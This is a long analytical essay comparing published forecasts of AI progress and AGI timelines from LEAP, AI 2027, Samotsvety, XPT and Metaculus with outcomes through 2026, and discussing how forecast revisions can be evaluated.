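The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The 421 people who answered were unusually bullish: half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median forecasts and the results:

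| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
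| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, apart from the one for Cybench. Some people answered after OpenAI had announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench, so they had less of the year's progress left to predict. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

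The forecasters expected about three times as much public concern as there turned out to be, but only about half the revenue. The survey's starting figure for revenue was several months old, which explains part of the shortfall. But even tripling the true figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, would have given only $19 billion, and revenue actually grew almost fivefold.

Metaculus asked the same revenue question in *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024). The estimate from 13 forecasters was $29.9 billion, which was almost exactly right. They could update it until 31 December 2025, so its accuracy probably owes more to the year's financial news than to foresight.

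### LEAP's forecasts and what happened

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The surveys began in June 2025 and are due to continue through 2028. Panelists explain their reasoning in writing, and experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. For most quantities, panelists give a central forecast, a low figure that they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding.

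A few questions depend on the panel's own future opinion. On one of them, the average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but changed the wording after readers pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

Most of LEAP's questions are about 2030 or 2040, but AI has already overtaken several of the forecasts:

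| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | 75% | not given | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, 2026 | 14% | not given | not given | at least 33% soon after the survey |
| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic yearly revenue, end of 2026 | not given | $90 billion | not given | over $100 billion by August 2026 |
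| AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027 | 10% | similar | similar | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |

FrontierMath's problems might take a doctoral student several days. Only 23% of experts and 6% of the public thought AI would reach 90% on them by the end of 2030. The 94% figure comes from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Traders also disagreed. At different times, one small Manifold market, *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, gave AI a 57% chance of scoring at least 80% by the end of 2026, while *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score* gave it a 27% chance of scoring at least 85% by then.

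LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a score of 33% on the benchmark's hardest problems at the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed in December 2025, and Todd puts the best score for that year at 53%. These percentages exaggerate the jump, because there were only 15 problems in the hardest group. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and 53% corresponds to eight. One reader noted that earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one.

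METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizons". A system's 80% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the system completes 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when its survey opened on 20 April 2026. Three days before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

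The panel's mistaken forecast implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes log₂(3.4/1.5), or about 1.2, doublings, and 8.4 months of the year remained. That April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened its estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. At those rates, the horizon would reach 5.5 to 6.4 hours by the end of the year. In November, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

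Revenue also passed the forecast early. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Axios (2026) reported about $120 billion in July, with 60% of it, or $72 billion, from Anthropic. Epoch's lower figure is probably closer, because Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's securities filing gave third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, a rate of $68 billion a year.

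The panel's most striking miss was in mathematics. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked about the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions of which mathematicians had solved only one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median expert's chance of AI solving one, or substantially helping to, as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Two months later, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The prize rules require at least two years for checking after publication before any award.

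Many panelists with low forecasts stressed that only one problem had fallen in 25 years. If solutions kept arriving at that rate, the chance of at least one within t years would be

1 − e^(−t/25),

or about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. Those are almost exactly the median expert's answers, so the panel in effect expected AI to solve these problems about as quickly as people had. Panelists with high forecasts often cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind in January 2025 that his company was "close to solving" one of the problems. Others dismissed it as corporate talk. It turned out to be better evidence than the historical rate, although the solution came from OpenAI.

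### Todd's comparison of the forecasters

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of actual progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI researchers had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. He suggests that someone who had read a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

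Todd includes his own mistakes. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2026, and gave it a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. In October, his forecast of six hours for METR's 80% time horizon looked on track, and his forecast of $225 billion in AI company revenue looked too high. He also cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics.

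Todd chose which questions to discuss, and he had argued in March 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030. The timing of his comparison matters even more. If AI reaches a score in 2026 that a forecaster expected in 2030, we know at once that the forecast was too slow, but we can't know until 2030 whether another forecaster expected too much by then. Any early count of long-range forecasts therefore overstates the share that were too slow, just as a count of resolved Metaculus questions overstates the share of "yes" outcomes. This doesn't explain the forecasts for the end of 2026, which AI passed in a few months, but it makes the overall pattern look more one-sided than it may prove to be.

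It is also less certain which group expects faster AI progress. In spring 2026, superforecasters forecast slightly longer METR time horizons than experts did, and expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, two years before the experts' median date. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their expectations of AI's long-term impact about twice as much as the experts had. They may have been slower to raise their expectations in 2025 and then caught up.

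Company leaders look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent public predictions. The only one of its five settled predictions to come true was that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad by 2025. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code that year. The site looks for the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most. Amodei's prediction still roughly fits Todd's rule, at least for his own company. According to Infobae's report on an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions that September.

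### How the authors graded "AI 2027"

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. Lifland was one of the five authors. The scenario includes many figures, such as company revenue and benchmark scores, so readers can check how closely events have followed it.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated a "pace of progress" for each figure they graded. A pace of 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. For instance, the scenario's leading company was worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, a pace of roughly a third.

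Lifland and Kokotajlo then grouped the predictions by subject and combined the groups, so that a subject with many predictions would not dominate. This put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A simple average of all the predictions gives 75% and their median 84%, but they considered these worse indicators. The result for a single prediction can also depend on which version of the forecast is used. METR's time horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of one version and 0.66 times the pace of the original version, which contained an error.

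They convert a pace into dates by dividing the time each event took in the scenario by the pace. In the scenario, AI automates coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that automation would take 32 months and arrive in late 2027.

By July 2026 new data had raised the estimate to about 75%, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90% in August. Part of the August rise may have come from leaving out the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025. One of these, the scenario's prediction that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, was far too high, as the best system scored 74.5%.

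Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, though they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet. They also reported clear misses. Public concern about AI grew much less than they expected, and China had not merged its AI projects or made computing power a top priority, both of which it did in the scenario. Revenue was higher than in the scenario. According to Todd, "AI 2027" gave the largest AI company annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

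The authors had chosen 2027 as the single most likely year but thought it more likely than not that AI would take longer, so a pace below 100% does not mean they expected too much. Lifland's median date for AI that could outperform the best human programmers was 2030. Steady progress toward that date would have been about a third of the scenario's pace, so AI has moved roughly twice as fast as his median implied.

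Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were surprised again in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* puts the speed-up from AI at a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of "AI 2027" on this measure. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. The new figure is uncertain, because METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

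### Capabilities and economic effects

Todd and most of the other forecasters he compares expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and so far they have been right. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, and called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

People can expect fast technical progress and slow economic change without contradicting themselves. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public about the US economy. The median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030, but annual GDP growth of only 2.5% and a small fall in the share of people working or looking for work.

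These forecasts have not faced a hard test yet. GDP and employment rarely change much in 18 months, so anyone who extended the usual trend would have done equally well. The forecasts for 2030 are more informative because they allow time for AI to spread through the economy, but nobody can score them yet. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, partly because of investment in AI. One quarter doesn't refute a forecast of 2.5%, but it is a reason not to conclude yet that the cautious forecasters were right.

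Forecasters were too cautious about AI's economic success. Both the AI Digest's readers and LEAP's superforecasters underestimated AI revenue. According to Todd, people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, while most forecasters had predicted about 4%. A company's revenue can grow fivefold in a year and still be tiny compared with a national economy, so forecasters could be far too low on OpenAI's revenue and about right on GDP.

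### One shared error or several

The same improvements in AI models caused the forecasting failures on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, METR's time horizon and the Millennium Prize problems, so the four failures are not independent. Training a model to reason through long problems usually improves it at both mathematics and programming. If the errors on each pair of these questions had a correlation of 0.8, the formula for correlated questions given earlier implies that the four would carry about as much information as 1.2 independent questions.

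Todd's account of his own mistakes supports the same conclusion. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and early the next year he couldn't tell whether this would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. LEAP's experts made a larger error of the same kind in forecasting METR's horizon, implicitly assuming that it would double every seven months. Such errors compound quickly because something that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, while something that doubles every four months grows eightfold.

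The forecasters' errors are also not independent. LEAP compared its four kinds of expert in pairs on every question with a clear link to AI progress, and found a significant difference in only 32 of 408 comparisons, little more than chance would produce. When computer scientists, economists and policy researchers all give about the same number and it turns out too low, they have probably all made the same mistake.

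Forecasters have not consistently underestimated AI progress. The researchers who gave dates for 32 milestones were about right overall, and so were the AI Digest's readers on most benchmarks in 2025. The clearest underestimates fall into two periods: 2021 to 2023, when language models improved suddenly, and mid-2025 onwards, when the faster trend continued. Because the missed forecasts cluster in this way, they are closer to two independent observations than to a dozen or more.

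Two observations are still a reason to suspect that the next capability forecast will be too slow, but correcting for this is difficult because forecasters also learn from their misses. Todd had changed his method by the end of 2025, and he says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their doubling times in April 2026. Speeding up their newer forecasts to allow for the old error may correct it twice, although even those forecasts turned out to be too slow in November.

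## AI timeline estimates side by side

Samotsvety, the Metaculus crowd, and the superforecasters and experts in the XPT and LEAP have all given dates for AGI, and their median years range from 2027 to 2060. Part of this gap exists because they answered different questions at different times, the earliest before ChatGPT was released. A few of the forecasts are similar enough in question and date to give an idea of how much of the gap would remain without those differences.

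Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023) reports the XPT's answers, which participants could change until 31 October 2022. Metaculus has two questions, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) and *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), which sets easier tests. The last two rows of the table come from the AI Futures Project, which produced "AI 2027", and show the personal forecasts of six people, including Lifland. Samotsvety as a group had no part in them. A dash means the group gave no figure.

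| Group | Date of forecast | Forecasters | What has to happen | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year or other figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | September 2022 | 11 | AI replaces human labour cheaply, or changes the world as much | – | – | 73% | 32% within 20 years |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | 8 | AI passes an adversarial Turing test | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2041 |
| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | 27–32 | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | – |
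| XPT experts | October 2022 | 12–15 | Same | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | – |
| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | 32–34 | "Advanced AI" passes four tests | – | – | – | 2060 |
| XPT experts | October 2022 | 23–24 | Same | – | – | – | 2046 |
| XPT superforecasters, later survey | November 2022 to February 2023 | 78 | Same as Samotsvety in 2022 | – | – | – | 13% by 2070 |
| XPT experts, later survey | November 2022 to February 2023 | 59 | Same | – | – | – | 25% by 2070 |
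| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | October 2022 | not given | Easier set of tests | – | – | – | 2028 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | October 2025 | about 1,700 | Same | – | – | – | October 2027 |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | October 2022 | not given | Four tests, including robotics | – | – | – | 2040 |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | February 2026 | nearly 2,000 | Same | – | – | – | 2033 |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | late 2026 | about 1,900 | Same | – | – | – | April 2030 |
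| Manifold (play money) | undated | not given | Same | – | – | – | 2036 (average, not median) |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | panel of about 60 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | – | just over 40% | 80% | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | panel of about 339 | Same | – | about 40% | 80% | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project authors | November 2026 | 6 | AI replaces a company's AI researchers | – | – | – | probably in 2027 |
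| AI Futures Project authors | November 2026 | 6 | AI can do all white-collar work | – | – | – | 35–65% before 2028 |

Second-hand accounts of these figures can be unreliable. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a forecast review from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts Samotsvety's 2023 estimate for 2030 at about 28%. Samotsvety's own table gives 31%, the average of eight answers between 20% and 40%. Pooling the same answers by the geometric mean of odds gives 30%. The review also lists Metaculus, the XPT's superforecasters and Samotsvety as using the same definition, but each used a different one.

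LEAP's median years look earlier than they are. The panelists gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and then a date on the assumption that it does. For the experts, the chance by 2050 is therefore

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4,

or 40%, compared with Samotsvety's 63%. To find the year by which AGI is more likely than not, we need the point where the second answer reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the experts' 50% and 75% points as 2050 and 2065, and a straight line between them reaches 62.5% in about 2057. This treats the panel's median answers as if one person had given them all, so it is only approximate. It still means that quoting "2050" beside Samotsvety's 2041 understates the difference by several years.

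### What would count as AGI

In January 2023 Samotsvety asked when an AI system would pass an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to identify the machine and the human participants try hard to prove they are human. The humans had to be among the top 5% at answering questions on general and specialist subjects, and could consult experts. The machine would pass if at least half of the judges rated it as more human than at least a third of the people. Samotsvety told its members to follow the spirit of this definition, because a system might do enormously valuable work for years and still be recognizable as a machine in conversation.

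Metaculus's "general AI" question has four conditions, including a Turing test and general robotic ability. 80,000 Hours thinks these conditions are too strict in one way and too loose in another. Robotics lags behind other kinds of AI, so a system could do most office work and still not qualify. A system could also meet all four conditions without being able to carry out a long project or have an original scientific idea.

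The XPT's "advanced AI" question used some of the same conditions. A system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. Hadshar places the question between the two Metaculus questions in difficulty.

The XPT's other AGI question depended on Bostrom's judgement. This avoids arguments about test conditions, but forecasters had to predict what Bostrom would say as well as what AI would do. It is also an odd criterion for distant dates, because Bostrom was born in 1973 and would be 127 in 2100. The superforecasters' 74.8% for that year can hardly depend on his own verdict.

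LEAP uses a vote of its panelists instead of a philosopher. More than half must agree that a commercially available system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A system would not qualify if it fell short in even one occupation, or if a company kept it for its own use, however capable it was.

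The AI Futures Project's "superhuman AI researcher" milestone could be reached inside a single company, when that company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. The definition does not require the system to be good at law, medicine or sales. The project has a separate milestone, "top-expert-dominating AI", for systems at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is closer to LEAP's AGI, but harder in one respect because AI must match the best experts instead of the top tenth of professionals.

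Automating AI research may not lead quickly to AGI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that evidence of faster AI research bears only on the automation of AI research. People who expect AGI much later often accept that AI will take over that work, but they doubt that the resulting systems will soon master other fields, where useful data may be slow to collect. A date for an automated AI researcher therefore can't be used as a date for AGI unless we assume that AGI would follow soon after.

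### How much disagreement is left

The best comparison in the table, which summaries of these forecasts tend to miss, is between XPT participants and Samotsvety on AGI. After the XPT ended, the organisers asked participants for the probability of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Samotsvety had used essentially the same definition in September 2022, at the request of the FTX Foundation, a charity that funded work on AI risk. The two sets of forecasts were made at most five months apart.

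The median XPT superforecaster gave a 13% probability by 2070. Samotsvety gave 32% by 2042 and 73% by 2100, and interpolating linearly between those figures gives about 52% by 2070. The two groups, both with excellent short-run records, therefore differed by nearly 40 percentage points on almost the same question at almost the same time.

Samotsvety's ties to effective altruism don't explain the gap. The five members who had no close ties to the movement when they joined gave AGI a 77% chance by 2100, higher than the whole group's figure. The same straight-line estimate puts their figure for 2070 at about 51%.

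The groups overlapped somewhat, since about 26% of the superforecasters thought AGI by 2070 was at least as likely as not. Effort may also have mattered, because Samotsvety's members had spent weeks discussing a report on AI risk, while the XPT survey involved no discussion and offered no prizes for accuracy. Hadshar found signs of careless answers. About 38% of the superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years (by 2072), but only 26% gave it at least even odds by 2070. Among experts, the figures were 61% and 36%. The two extra years are too few to explain the difference in either group.

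On 31 October 2022, the day the XPT closed, the Metaculus median for "general AI" was 2040. The XPT superforecasters' median for "advanced AI" was 2060, even though that definition used easier tests, so adjusting for the definitions would widen the 20-year gap. The XPT's experts were much closer to Metaculus, with a median of 2046.

The superforecasters were also uncertain about their median date. Their typical 90% range for advanced AI ran from 2035 to 2120, so they considered 2040 early but possible. That range includes the dates from Metaculus and Samotsvety.

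The same people can also give very different answers when the definition changes. The XPT superforecasters who took the later survey had given advanced AI even odds of arriving by 2060, yet most gave AGI a much smaller chance of arriving by 2070. On Metaculus, forecasts for the weaker and stronger definitions were 12 years apart in October 2022 and about six years apart in October 2025. The effect is even larger among AI researchers. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace, described by 80,000 Hours, they gave even odds that by 2047 AI would do every task better or more cheaply than people, but only a 20% chance that by 2079 it would automate every occupation. This gap is hard to explain, because occupations are made up of tasks.

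The sharpest contrast in the table is for 2030, where Samotsvety gave 31% and the XPT's superforecasters gave 1%. Much of that gap probably comes from differing definitions of AGI. Someone could reasonably expect a machine to pass a Turing test in 2029 and also expect Bostrom to withhold the term "AGI" for years afterwards. But the comparisons for 2070 and for Metaculus don't have this definitional problem, and they also show that Samotsvety and Metaculus forecasters expected AGI much sooner than the superforecasters did.

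The gap had not closed by spring 2026. Metaculus had a median of 2033 in February, while LEAP's panelists gave 2047 and 2050 in April and May. The LEAP dates would be later still if they allowed for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The definitions differ too much for an exact comparison, because Metaculus requires robotics and LEAP requires better performance than most professionals in every office job. Differences in who takes part probably matter too. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus's AGI forecasters are unusually interested in AI, whereas LEAP recruited economists and policy researchers as well as people who build AI systems.

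Superforecasters and experts now give similar answers, and the superforecasters are no longer the more sceptical group. In 2022 the XPT's experts put the chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2050 at more than twice the superforecasters' figure. In 2026 LEAP's superforecasters expected AGI three years earlier than its experts did. The panels had different members and used different definitions, so we can't say exactly how far the superforecasters moved.

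### Why Samotsvety's estimate rose

Samotsvety met on 21 January 2023 to update its estimate at the request of Epoch, a research organisation that studies AI trends. The group described its 2022 figures as "a bit lower" than the new ones, which is fair for 2100, where the figure rose from 73% to 81%. The change was much larger for the nearer future. A straight line between the new figures for 2030 and 2050 gives about 51% by late 2042, compared with 32% in the forecast made four months earlier.

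The group gave three reasons for the change. Its members had spent more time thinking, including about whether they mostly heard arguments from people who expected AGI soon. They had also used the latest AI systems extensively and seen other people build new applications with them. Finally, they took Microsoft's talks to invest more in OpenAI as further evidence.

The last reason was a change of method. Some members still gave substantial weight to estimates based on how long people had tried to build AGI without succeeding. The simplest of these is Laplace's law, which gives the probability of a first success within the next m years, after n years of failure, as

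m/(n + m + 1).

If we count from 1956, when AI became a research field, n was 67 in 2023. The formula then gives 9% by 2030, 28% by 2050 and 53% by 2100, all far below Samotsvety's figures. The formula uses no information about AI apart from its age, so advances such as ChatGPT don't affect its estimates. Most of the group had moved towards forecasting AI progress year by year, including the chance of a slowdown or a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. They thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely without such a war, though they were very unsure of that number.

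The new definition may explain part of the rise, although Samotsvety did not list it among its reasons. A machine could keep up with experts in conversation well before it could cheaply replace builders and nurses. Nobody asked the members both questions in January, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the new definition and how much from members changing their minds. The method of combining answers doesn't explain the rise. In 2022 Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds, and in 2023 the geometric mean and the plain average were nearly identical.

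The group had warned about self-selection, but it is a poor explanation for the rise because the participants were very similar to those in 2022. It could still have raised both estimates. Eight of Samotsvety's sixteen members didn't submit a forecast. If each of them had said 15% for 2030, the average for the whole group would have been 23% instead of 31%.

The eight forecasters also differed considerably. Six had median years between 2034 and 2039, and the other two had 2050 and 2060. The median of these eight years is 2038, three years earlier than the published average, because the two late dates raise the average. Two members did not reach a 90% chance of AGI at any date, since they thought there was a 10% to 20% chance that a catastrophe would prevent it. Samotsvety's average year for reaching 90%, 2164, excludes them.

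The published table also includes "95%" intervals, which are the average plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the members' answers. They reflect the spread of those answers, not the group's uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. For the year by which AGI has a 90% chance of arriving, the interval starts in 2008, fifteen years before the group met.

### The dispute over LEAP's 23%

LEAP's first survey asked about AI progress by 2030, but the answers can't fill the table's empty cells because they are predicted vote shares rather than probabilities. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one in December 2030 as the best match for what had happened. In the rapid description, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes any human software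 engineer and develops cancer cures by itself. On average, the experts predicted that 28% of the panel would choose slow progress and 23% would choose rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the 23% figure as a probability.

Yarrow Bouchard noticed the mistake, and *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) sets out the original criticism. The blogger titotal then showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the report had mixed up three questions: how likely rapid progress is, how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common answer, and what share of the panel will choose it. The survey had asked only the third question.

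An example adapted from titotal's shows how much this matters. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, they expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, they expect 20% to choose it anyway. LEAP scores answers by squared error, so the panelist's best answer is the average of the two shares, weighted by their probabilities:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

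Under a rule based on absolute error, the best answer would be 20%. Neither number is the panelist's actual belief. Few people would do this calculation in the middle of a long survey, and at least one panelist, the superforecaster David Mathers, said he had misread the question. Since nobody knows how many others did the same, we can't infer a probability from the 23%.

The institute corrected the wording in its report and in its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. It defended the question itself, arguing that a vote in 2030 can be scored, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". Ezra Karger also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted both points but still wanted the survey to ask directly for the probability of rapid progress, with a scoreable question beside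 it. That seems right, because most readers want to know that probability.

Bouchard raised a separate problem that rewording the results can't fix. The slow scenario already includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, so anyone who expected less than that had no scenario that matched their view. Reading such an ambitious "slow" scenario might also have led others to raise their estimates.

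LEAP's 2026 question about AGI is clearer because panelists estimate the probability that a majority of the panel will agree that AGI has arrived, but their answers still combine a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will argue for five years about whether it has arrived should answer 2045.

### Changes since 2023

Metaculus's "general AI" question shows how much a forecast can depend on when it was made. The definition has stayed the same, but the median has moved by decades. In 2020, the median was about 50 years away. It was 2040 in October 2022 and about 2031 in early 2025, then rose to 2033 by February 2026 and fell to April 2030 late that year.

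Well-known individual forecasters revised their estimates in a similar pattern. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked people who had published at least two dated forecasts with roughly similar definitions. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. Several then moved them later during 2025, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Peter Wildeford, the winner of the 2025 contest on Scott Alexander's blog. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. FutureSearch points out that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. A forecaster who expects to move to an earlier date already has a reason to do so now.

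The AI Futures Project has changed its estimates the most. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. By November Lifland and colleagues all thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Lifland's expected date had therefore moved more than two and a half years earlier in seven months, even though a superhuman AI researcher is a more demanding milestone than an automated coder.

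The authors say the biggest single influence was METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. They also tried several simple extrapolations. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives the second half of 2027, as does extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs. Extending staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. These results are close, but two of the three rely on Anthropic's reports about itself, and the authors acknowledge that the staff estimates may be too high.

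Other people changed their views at the same time. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and also notes that there are many sceptics. LEAP's experts gave AGI about a 20% chance by 2039, while the AI Futures Project's forecasters give 35% to 65% for a similar system before 2028. LEAP's latest AGI forecasts date from before METR's November findings, so some of the gap reflects six months of news, but that can hardly explain all of it.

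Samotsvety's last group estimate for AGI dates from January 2023, two months before GPT-4 was released. It predates most of the progress that has changed the other forecasts. The Metaculus median is now about ten years earlier than it was in autumn 2022. Samotsvety's members may have changed their estimates too, but Lifland's new forecast doesn't show by how much, because he was one of ten contributors to the 2023 estimate and has worked on AI forecasting ever since.

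## How a timeline can be judged before it resolves

No AGI question has resolved yet, but there is already some evidence about how good the timelines are. Forecasters keep revising their answers, early deadlines such as 2030 are close, and most timelines imply shorter-term forecasts, some of which resolve each year.

### What revisions can reveal

FutureSearch advises forecasters to make an expected revision at once. More precisely, a coherent forecaster's current probability equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

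A forecast need not be equally likely to rise or fall. A comment on *Is Metaculus slow to update* gives the example of rolling a ten-sided die once a day for ten days and asking whether a zero will come up. The right forecast starts at about 65% and falls every day that no zero appears, reaching 10% before the last roll. The small chance of a sudden jump to 100% balances these steady falls. In the same way, the probability of AGI by 2040 should fall a little in most years if AGI doesn't arrive and nothing else changes, so a steady rise needs another explanation.

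The size of the revisions matters as well as their direction. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. When a forecaster moves from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

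(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

For a coherent forecaster, q averages p, so the right-hand side averages zero and expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. No uncertainty remains once a question resolves, so a forecast that starts at p should accumulate p(1 − p) of movement on average by resolution.

A forecast that two coin tosses will both land heads starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to zero, and its total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, is 0.0625. If the first coin lands heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total of 0.3125. The average is 0.1875, which is the starting probability times the probability of the opposite outcome (0.25 × 0.75). By the same rule, a forecast that starts at 10% should accumulate 0.09 of movement on average.

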